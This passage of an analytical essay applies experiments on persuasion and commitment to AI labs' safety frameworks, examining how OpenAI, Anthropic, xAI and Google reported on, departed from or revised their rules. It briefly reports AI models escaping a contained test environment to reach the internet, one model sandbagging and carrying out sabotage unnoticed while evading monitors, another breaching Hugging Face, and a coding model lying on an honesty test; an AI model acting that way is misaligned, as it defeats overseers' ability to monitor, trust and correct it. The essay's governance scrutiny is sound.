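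Nobody knows why these subjects behaved as they did. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some may not have understood what commitment does, while others may have misjudged the receivers or copied in the first stage what they planned to do in the second. The first stage was also harder, since it required a plan for both colors. A company with lawyers, advisers and far more than $2 at stake should be less prone to such errors. Still, a lab that publishes a framework loose enough to permit any verdict acts like a commitment-blind sender and gives up the persuasive power that a tighter rule would give it.

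In theory, requiring evidence that is hard to fake would not change how much a fully committed lab reveals, but in the experiment it roughly tripled the correlation between the truth and what receivers guessed. This gap gives regulators a reason to demand such evidence even from a lab that is already bound by its policy.

### How far receivers discounted a policy

Receivers took χ into account. After seeing the message "red", a receiver could use the announced policy alone to calculate the probability that the ball was red. At χ = 1, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often when this probability was above 50% than when it was below. At χ = 0.2, the difference was only 6 points. Receivers were right to respond less, because the message had probably not come from the announced policy. When senders could only withhold information, the corresponding differences after an empty message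 were 56 points at χ = 1 and 14 points at χ = 0.2.

So people can recognize that a weakly binding published rule deserves little weight. But these subjects knew χ exactly and saw the policy as a set of percentages. Someone reading a system card is given neither the value of χ nor a policy stated in percentages, and the experiment doesn't show how well people estimate χ for themselves.

Even with this help, receivers differed widely in how much proof they wanted. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a simpler version of the experiment with 70 subjects, full commitment and no empty message. Nearly nine in ten receivers applied a consistent cutoff for proof in more than 80% of their guesses, but only a quarter had a cutoff within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some were too skeptical and others too easily convinced.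 In the main treatment with lying and χ = 0.2, the closest to cheap talk, every receiver whose cutoff was clearly wrong was too trusting.

If a lab's readers vary this much, a policy that leaves their belief at exactly 50% will persuade only some of them. With full commitment, a sender would have done best against the actual receivers by calling about 37% of blue balls red, instead of the theoretical half. A lab that loses commitment power should also lose its readers gradually, starting with the most skeptical, rather than all at once as in the model with identical receivers.

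Receivers also reacted to the wording of a message, whereas a Bayesian would look only at how often the sender used each word for each color. In the simpler version, when the evidence made red at least 50% likely, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% of the time if it was "blue". When the evidence made red less than 50% likely, the figures were 21% and 5%. A verdict of "cleared" may likewise persuade some readers through its wording, regardless of the policy behind it.

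Another treatment, with 72 subjects, changed the payoffs so that receivers should guess red only if it was at least 75% likely. Senders then told the truth more often. On the more lenient measure, the information they sent rose from 0.30 to 0.42, short of the 0.63 the theory predicted. Some senders still chose policies that would have persuaded a Bayesian receiver only under the old cutoff. A regulator that raises its standard might therefore get better reports but also have to reject labs that failed to adjust.

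### Trusting what is missing

A lab that reports no false results can still leave out bad ones. This would gain it nothing if readers were as skeptical as the theory of unraveling requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information but not misstate it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe both the withholding of bad news and the lack of suspicion as the usual finding when only one attribute matters to the receiver.

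Readers of safety reports mostly lack such feedback, so they have less chance than these subjects to learn suspicion from experience.

A lab can also run many tests and publish the best few. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of selection with saying nothing. The researchers gave senders no commitment power in any treatment and varied the amount of evidence. Their 414 subjects, students at Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds, and the researchers analyzed the last 15. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. It held balls marked A, B, C or D, and A's made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender knew the color of the urn, saw balls drawn from it and could show the receiver one or three of them, depending on the treatment. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn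 was red, and the sender earned more when this estimate was higher.

Senders showed about two thirds of the balls they had drawn when they could show all of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as they were allowed, usually the best ones, so a rule against silence would have changed almost nothing.

Receivers were too optimistic in all six treatments, by 5 to 12 percentage points on average. They made errors of similar size about hidden balls and about hand-picked ones, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. When a receiver saw a single A and the sender had drawn only one ball, the urn was 82% likely to be red, and receivers' average guess was also 82%. When the sender chose from 50 balls, almost any urn would have supplied an A, so the true probability would be about 50% if the sender always showed the best ball,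 but receivers guessed 64%.

Some of that remaining trust was justified, because a minority of senders avoided misleading people. When the urn was yellow, these "deception-averse" senders held back their best balls and often showed their worst. They made up 17% of the senders who could show three balls out of 50, and earned less as a result, averaging 51 points per round against 65 for those who played close to the theoretical optimum. Their restraint made reports more informative than the theory predicts. It is unclear whether a company would show the same restraint, since its staff may also be averse to deception but its competitors can profit from deceiving people.

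The next table gives the correlation between the color of the urn and the receiver's actual guess.

| Balls drawn | Sender could show one | Sender could show three |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the sender could show | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Receivers learned far more when the sender had drawn only the three balls shown than when the sender had picked those three from 50. Showing three times as many balls helped receivers a lot when the sender had 10 to choose from, but not at all when the sender had 50. This suggests that requiring labs to publish more test results in system cards will achieve little if they can cheaply run many more tests than they must report. The students knew how many balls the sender had drawn, but readers of a system card would have to guess how many tests the lab had run, and so how much to discount the results.

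Farina and colleagues also simulated a rule forcing senders to disclose in the treatment where they drew just one ball and could show it. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the disclosed balls correctly on average. The benefit was small partly because the rule also stopped deception-averse senders from hiding a misleading A. Farina and colleagues discuss requiring particular items of evidence instead, which would give senders less choice over what to show, but warn that this could also reduce what receivers learn.

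That warning makes sense because the choice of evidence can itself be informative. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, studied a researcher who wants approval for a treatment and can test it at one of two sites. The treatment works at each site with probability 1/2. In one condition, the researcher secretly learns whether it works at one site before choosing where to run the trial. The sensible strategy is to run the trial at that site if the treatment works there and at the other site if it doesn't.

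This raises the share of successful trials from 50% to 75%. After a success, the treatment works at two thirds of the sites on average, compared with three quarters if the researcher had chosen blindly. But a failure now proves that the treatment works at neither site, whereas a failure in a blind trial would leave a 50% chance that it works at the other one. An evaluator with a low bar for approval therefore gains from the researcher's secret knowledge. An evaluator who requires the treatment to work at 70% of sites on average should refuse approval even after a success.

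The subjects who played researchers mostly followed the sensible strategy, but those who played evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions. As a result, researchers gained from secret knowledge at every approval standard Degan and colleagues tried, although they would have lost at some standards against fully rational evaluators. Evaluators gained when their standard was low or intermediate and lost when it was moderately high. A regulator with a high standard for severe AI risks therefore has more reason than most receivers to insist on choosing the tests itself.

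## The record: did labs' reports follow their published frameworks?

A reader who wants to compare a system card with a safety framework must first establish which framework the lab was following, which the students in these experiments did not have to do. At OpenAI this is unclear, because the company has had two frameworks in force since May 2026. It wrote one to satisfy the law and rates its models under the other.

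### OpenAI's missing tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the one written for the law, covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", numbered 1 to 3. A model reaches Tier 3 for cyber offense if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by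 monitoring models after release.

In its system cards, OpenAI instead rates models "High" or "Critical" under the older Preparedness Framework, in three categories that only partly match the four above. The table compares the categories, using the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol and the November card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Category in the governance framework | Tiers defined | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
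|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High | Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Three | High (biological and chemical only) | High (biological and chemical only) |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Below High (AI self-improvement only) | High (AI self-improvement only) |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No rating | No rating |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber. Forlini reported that neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the GPT-6 Astra card mentions the tiers. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log that month, but none added the tiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published on launch day, cites only the Preparedness Framework.

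OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same pattern as the earlier card. Its chapter on dangerous capabilities again covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Its overall ratings, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), again use "High" and "Critical". GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for self-improvement, a risk that the governance framework places under loss of control. OpenAI therefore now reports more about loss of control than it did in the summer, but it still doesn't assign a tier.

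The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. The law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The main allegation is that OpenAI failed to publish a required risk assessment for loss of control. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models broke out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

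Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that a company must follow the rules it sets. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" it complies. It again called the Preparedness Framework its foundation and said that the governance framework explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The reply doesn't explain why the cards contain no tiers.

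The GPT-5.6 card has about eleven pages on biological and chemical capabilities and another eleven on cybersecurity, according to its contents list, so Forlini goes too far in saying that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories. OpenAI also says that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every move. This is close to the wording of Tier 3, so a reader can work out the tier for cyber offense.

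Test results on loss of control are harder to match to the framework's tiers. OpenAI devotes about fifty pages of the GPT-6 Astra card to alignment and to how well people can monitor the model, which both bear on this risk. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Tier 2 requires that a model can "reliably" evade detection. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra meets this standard, falls just short or is nowhere near it.

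The two frameworks also set different thresholds for severe harm. In the governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would therefore meet the first threshold but might fall below the second. A favorable rating under the Preparedness Framework does not show that a model would also get one under the framework written for the law.

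### What OpenAI promised to publish

In its section on reporting, OpenAI writes that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it says is what SB 53 calls a transparency report, and that at launch it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". This partly contradicts an argument OpenAI could make, that it promised to assess these risks but may keep the assessments to itself. Keeping the whole assessment private would break the promise to publish details.

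But a card without tier numbers doesn't clearly break OpenAI's promise. OpenAI promises only to publish "details", and doesn't say that these will include a tier. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets OpenAI leave some risks without a tier. It also calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

The absence of any loss-of-control assessment would be harder to defend. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from loss of control. The chapters on alignment and monitoring, which OpenAI could say contain the promised details, mostly report how often a model misbehaved in particular tests. A reader would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster from those rates. OpenAI might also have published the assessment elsewhere, since the framework allows for "other reporting".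 The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where it collects such documents, include system cards and addenda but nothing titled a Safety and Security Model Report.

One passage about OpenAI's internal procedure is less flexible. When it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable. An inspector with access to OpenAI's files could quickly check whether it followed this procedure for Astra, because the files should show which tiers it considered and what it concluded. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab assigned tiers and kept them private or never assigned any.

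The Midas Project thus has a stronger case on loss of control than on tiers in general. Publishing the tiers would also be of limited use, because OpenAI does not tie specific safeguards to any tier. It promises to adapt safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate", and to hold a model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A reader who learned that Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control would know more about how dangerous OpenAI considers the model, but not which safeguards OpenAI had to add.

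### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement some months before OpenAI did. Just before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a "voluntary safety policy" that describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

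Anthropic praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies, but the law covers only the commitments a company puts in its compliance framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and objects that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. This is an accuser's view, since Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, but the criticism applies equally to the tiers in OpenAI's governance framework.

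A lab has a legitimate reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from the document with stronger legal backing. If every sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, the lab's lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would never learn what the lab was aiming for. A voluntary policy can also go beyond current law and change quickly as testing methods improve. But this separation leaves the lab's more reassuring promises in the document with weaker legal backing.

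In the running example, suppose a lab's voluntary policy is to clear every safe model and one unsafe model in ten, while its legal framework allows it to clear up to half of the unsafe ones. A cleared model is about 81% likely to be safe if the lab follows the voluntary policy, but only 46% likely if it clears as many unsafe models as the legal framework allows. A reader who thinks the lab is equally likely to do either expects it to clear 210 of its 700 unsafe models, which makes a cleared model about 59% likely to be safe.

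A regulator with a 75% cutoff would then reject every cleared model, even if the lab had followed the stricter policy throughout. If the regulator had known this, it would have accepted all 370. A careful lab therefore has its own reason to state in each card which framework produced each verdict. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview at least reports tests under two of the company's frameworks, whereas OpenAI gives its ratings under one and leaves readers to work out what they would be under another.

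### Tests that nobody outside has seen

In other cases a lab released a model without the expected report but said it had done the testing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out. xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025 but did not publish a model card with the test results until August, about six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

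Google gave a similar answer in February 2026, although it is less clear what the company released. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend longer reasoning about a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether it had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

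A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The dates fit this inference but don't prove it. The two scores are weaker evidence because one comes from a mode that reasons for longer, which alone can raise a score.

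Even if Google was right about the underlying model, its first answer did not settle the question. The quoted commitment depends on how much performance improves, and a new reasoning mode can improve it a great deal without a new model. Google's second answer is more relevant because the commitment is to evaluate, which a company can do without publishing anything. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the extra tests before launch, but only Google knows whether it did.

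### Labs that interpret their own rules

In two other cases, the labs did publish reports, but critics found conflicts between the reports and the frameworks. One of them also involves xAI. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a full framework with an unusually clear rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

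xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks on its own, as coding models do. That seems right as a point about risk, but the exception would be troubling even if xAI had a good argument for it. A reader of the framework would have expected the rule to cover this model, and learned otherwise only when xAI released it.

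The company's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest, but one would also expect a score this close to the threshold if a lab had adjusted its model until it passed, or had been lucky. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a model with a true lying rate of 50.5% would score 49% or lower about one time in six. Readers could judge the result better if they knew how many times xAI ran the test and on how many versions of the model.

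The other case is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, before the company had its governance framework. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. Gallagher notes that OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but that it conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

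OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The company said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also said that the model had gone through its full testing process and had not demonstrated such autonomy.

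This defense has two weaknesses. According to Gallagher, OpenAI concedes that it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. The condition that excused it from adding safeguards therefore rests largely on its own judgment. OpenAI also clarified the rule in the same report where it published the model's results. In the persuasion models, the sender chooses its policy before it learns the state, but a lab that interprets its rule after seeing the results can choose the reading under which the model passes, whether or not anyone intends to cheat.

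Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. OpenAI disagrees, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. Three months later, OpenAI published the governance framework as a separate document for regulators and did not mention the dispute in the announcement.

### Two attempts to keep score

Individual cases show that labs sometimes depart from what readers thought they had promised, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure this more systematically. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting their capabilities and limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from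 theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, awarding points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

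The study is good evidence that most companies had not shown the public that they were keeping their commitments, but much weaker evidence about whether they were keeping them. A company that scored zero on this rubric may have protected its weights very well and said nothing about it, which is natural with security. A high score also does not establish that a company's disclosures were accurate or complete.

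In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would pause development.

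Because SaferAI was grading documents, it had to assume that the companies would keep their pledges. A company that wrote a detailed framework and ignored it would therefore score higher than one that wrote a short framework and followed it exactly. The low scores still matter because it is hard to check a report against a rule that contains no numbers.

Both methods would miss the failure that the persuasion models describe. Suppose the lab in the running example promises to clear only one unsafe model in ten, explains its method at length and publishes a card for every model. It would get the same high scores under both methods whether it cleared 70 of its 700 unsafe models, as promised, or all 700. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare individual verdicts with the evidence behind them. Gallagher cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, which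 found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks are still limited.

### Which departures leave a trace

Outsiders could raise each of these issues because the company had left two public facts that did not fit together. They noticed that Grok 4's card was late because they expected one and found none. They could question Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had published both a numerical threshold and a score above it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a concession OpenAI had published, and the suspicion about Deep Think arose because Google released another model a week later. Outsiders noticed the missing tiers because OpenAI had named them publicly four months earlier.

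A lab can apply a laxer pass mark than the one it published, or rerun a test until the model passes, without leaving any such mismatch. Its card can still be complete, on time and written in the framework's own terms. None of the cases above establishes that a lab did this, and establishing it would have required internal records. We therefore can't estimate χ from the public record, which omits departures that nobody noticed and the many occasions when a lab did what it had promised and watchdogs had nothing to report.

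Counting known violations can make a lab with a more precise framework look worse. Suppose that two labs each depart from their frameworks on 10 of 50 releases, so that χ is 0.8 for both. Outsiders detect nine of the ten departures at the first lab, which uses numerical thresholds, but only one at the second, which relies on holistic judgment. If the public punished labs according to the number of detected violations, every lab would have a reason to make its framework vaguer. xAI's 50% limit made its violation easy to detect, and in that respect its framework was better than those of competitors that set no measurable limits.

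The best evidence of what happens before a lab publishes a verdict comes from people inside the labs. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which could force the company to slow down. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The sender in the persuasion models faces the same temptation, and here it arose at a company with a strong reputation for safety. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but readers of its system cards from those years cannot independently check, because a verdict reached under pressure would look the same on the page as one reached without it.

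## The record: changing the framework instead of breaking it

A lab under pressure to declare a model harmless can also change the rule the model would fail. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, a change Karnofsky supported. Anthropic had not yet reached the capability levels at which it expected the promise to become a heavy burden, so it broke no rule. But anyone who expected the promise to hold at those levels was wrong.

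A revision is public, unlike a hidden departure from the framework, and how much it weakens the lab's commitment depends on timing. A lab that rewrites its framework before testing an AI model is announcing its policy in advance, like the sender in the persuasion models, and readers can judge the system card by the new rule. But if the lab can rewrite the framework after seeing the results, it is as free as a sender in cheap talk, even if it always obeys the version in force.

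Suppose the lab in the running example promises to clear only its 300 safe models, but can change this rule on the morning of a launch. If it did so only for unsafe models, the receiver would know that any model cleared after a last-minute change was unsafe. But suppose the lab also has innocent reasons to revise the framework just before 60 of its safe launches. If the receiver accepted those models, the lab would also revise before launching each of the 700 unsafe ones, and only 60 of the 760 models cleared after a revision would be safe. The receiver therefore rejects all of them, and the lab gets 240 models accepted instead of 300. So even an honest lab has a reason to revise well before it has results. Readers can see in the framework when it was revised, but they know when the lab saw its results only if the lab tells them.

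### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

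The next table compares version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels" | Recommendations for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone |
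| If a close rival is less careful | The promise still holds, by Anthropic's later account | No promise to delay |
| Future safeguards | Required for each level of capability | "Public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" |
| Reports | On capabilities and on safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

In version 3.0 Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close. In the other, every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. If even one close competitor can't make that case, neither promise applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is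 in.

The company's main argument is that if only the careful labs pause, the careless ones set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Governments have also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a reason for the change.

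Anthropic writes that it knew from the start that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and that it had hoped governments would be ready to help by then. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and that ambitious goals work better.

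The old promise did have some effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It says it could do this alone at reasonable cost. Anthropic kept the promise while that was affordable and withdrew it when it expected the cost to become prohibitive. A lab's record of meeting affordable requirements is weak evidence of whether it will meet expensive ones.

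Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, which it disclosed. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In the same revision, it stopped specifying tests in advance and required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

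In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the risks in question did not depend much on theft by these few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month, so it presumably knew it would soon have to meet the standard it was narrowing.

The timing of version 3.0 is less suspicious, though Anthropic knew something about its models' abilities. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misaligned models. It published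 a report on sabotage risk anyway, so it does not seem to have rewritten the policy to avoid that requirement.

Revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic published four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in the policy's first 20 months and five between February and July 2026, when it reached version 3.4. Some of these changes tightened the policy or made it clearer. In April, for example, Anthropic specified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the phrase was ambiguous.

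### OpenAI's limits on release

OpenAI has also loosened some rules and tightened others. The following table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the version of April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" | Models with High capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
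| Further development | Only models that score "high" or below after mitigation | At Critical capability, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with four levels | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of a tracked risk | A topic for research, with no capability thresholds |

Under its old rule, OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards, and it could release a model that first scored "high" if the safeguards brought the score down to "medium". Fortune (2025) therefore oversimplified the change when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium".

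In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, which came from rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, and called that method a "flawed approach". The criticism is reasonable because a model may score low just by refusing to answer, and a jailbreak could then restore its abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and top management makes the final decision. Outsiders could have compared a published score with a limit, but they cannot rerun this judgment. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman considers the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but "not much of a commitment", since OpenAI rarely says how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

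OpenAI explained in its change log that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. But "medium" had been the highest rating at which it could release a model, and OpenAI (2025) had restated that limit two months earlier in an update for the AI summit in Paris. Someone who read only the change log could easily miss that OpenAI had removed a limit on release.

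### If a rival goes first

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

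The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 80 when a rival releases a similar model at 30. OpenAI could go down to 31, but no lower unless someone else went below 30. If every lab followed the same rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But a single careless lab could lower the standard for all the others. The condition about overall risk would constrain them only weakly if each lab decided for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

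A clause like this is better for readers than an unplanned revision because they can allow for it in advance. The public acknowledgment is especially useful because readers then know when the clause applies. Suppose a lab normally clears one unsafe model in ten, but clears half of them when a rival has gone first. A cleared model is 81% likely to be safe in normal times and 46% likely when the clause applies. If the lab announces which rule it is using, a receiver that requires at least a 50% chance of safety accepts cleared models only in normal times. If the lab kept quiet and the clause applied 40% of the time, a cleared model would be 62% likely to be safe on average, and the receiver would accept them all, even when the clause applied.

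OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The three conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where necessary.

### A model arrives before the rules for it

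When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had no model with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before it had one. It described safeguards for High models over several pages but left those for Critical models to be specified later.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" the framework. It gave two reasons for urgency: the evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

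OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, before it had rewritten its framework. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was Critical under the 2025 definition and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI may still have followed its rule to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it set stricter security requirements, kept many Astra projects paused until they met them, and continued some training on a smaller scale. If those requirements amount to a Critical standard, the halt could end once OpenAI had specified them. But OpenAI set the standard, and judged whether Astra met it, when it already knew a good deal about Astra and was preparing to release it.

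OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it also paused some training for two weeks. This suggests that a lab can tighten its practice considerably before it updates its framework. It is weaker evidence that the framework caused the restraint, because OpenAI began the pause after the Hugging Face breach, which would have alarmed even a company with no framework.

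### Did the companies back away quietly?

A third-party review found that the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). NPR's *Here & Now* covered the review in July 2026.

The documents support saying that Anthropic "backed away" from its promise to pause and OpenAI from its ceiling on release. "Quietly" fits some changes better than others. Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a long post that admitted what had not worked. OpenAI was much less open in explaining why it dropped "medium." In a smaller change in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The change log inside the policy lists this, but the summary on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic,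 2026) describes "minor updates" and leaves it out.

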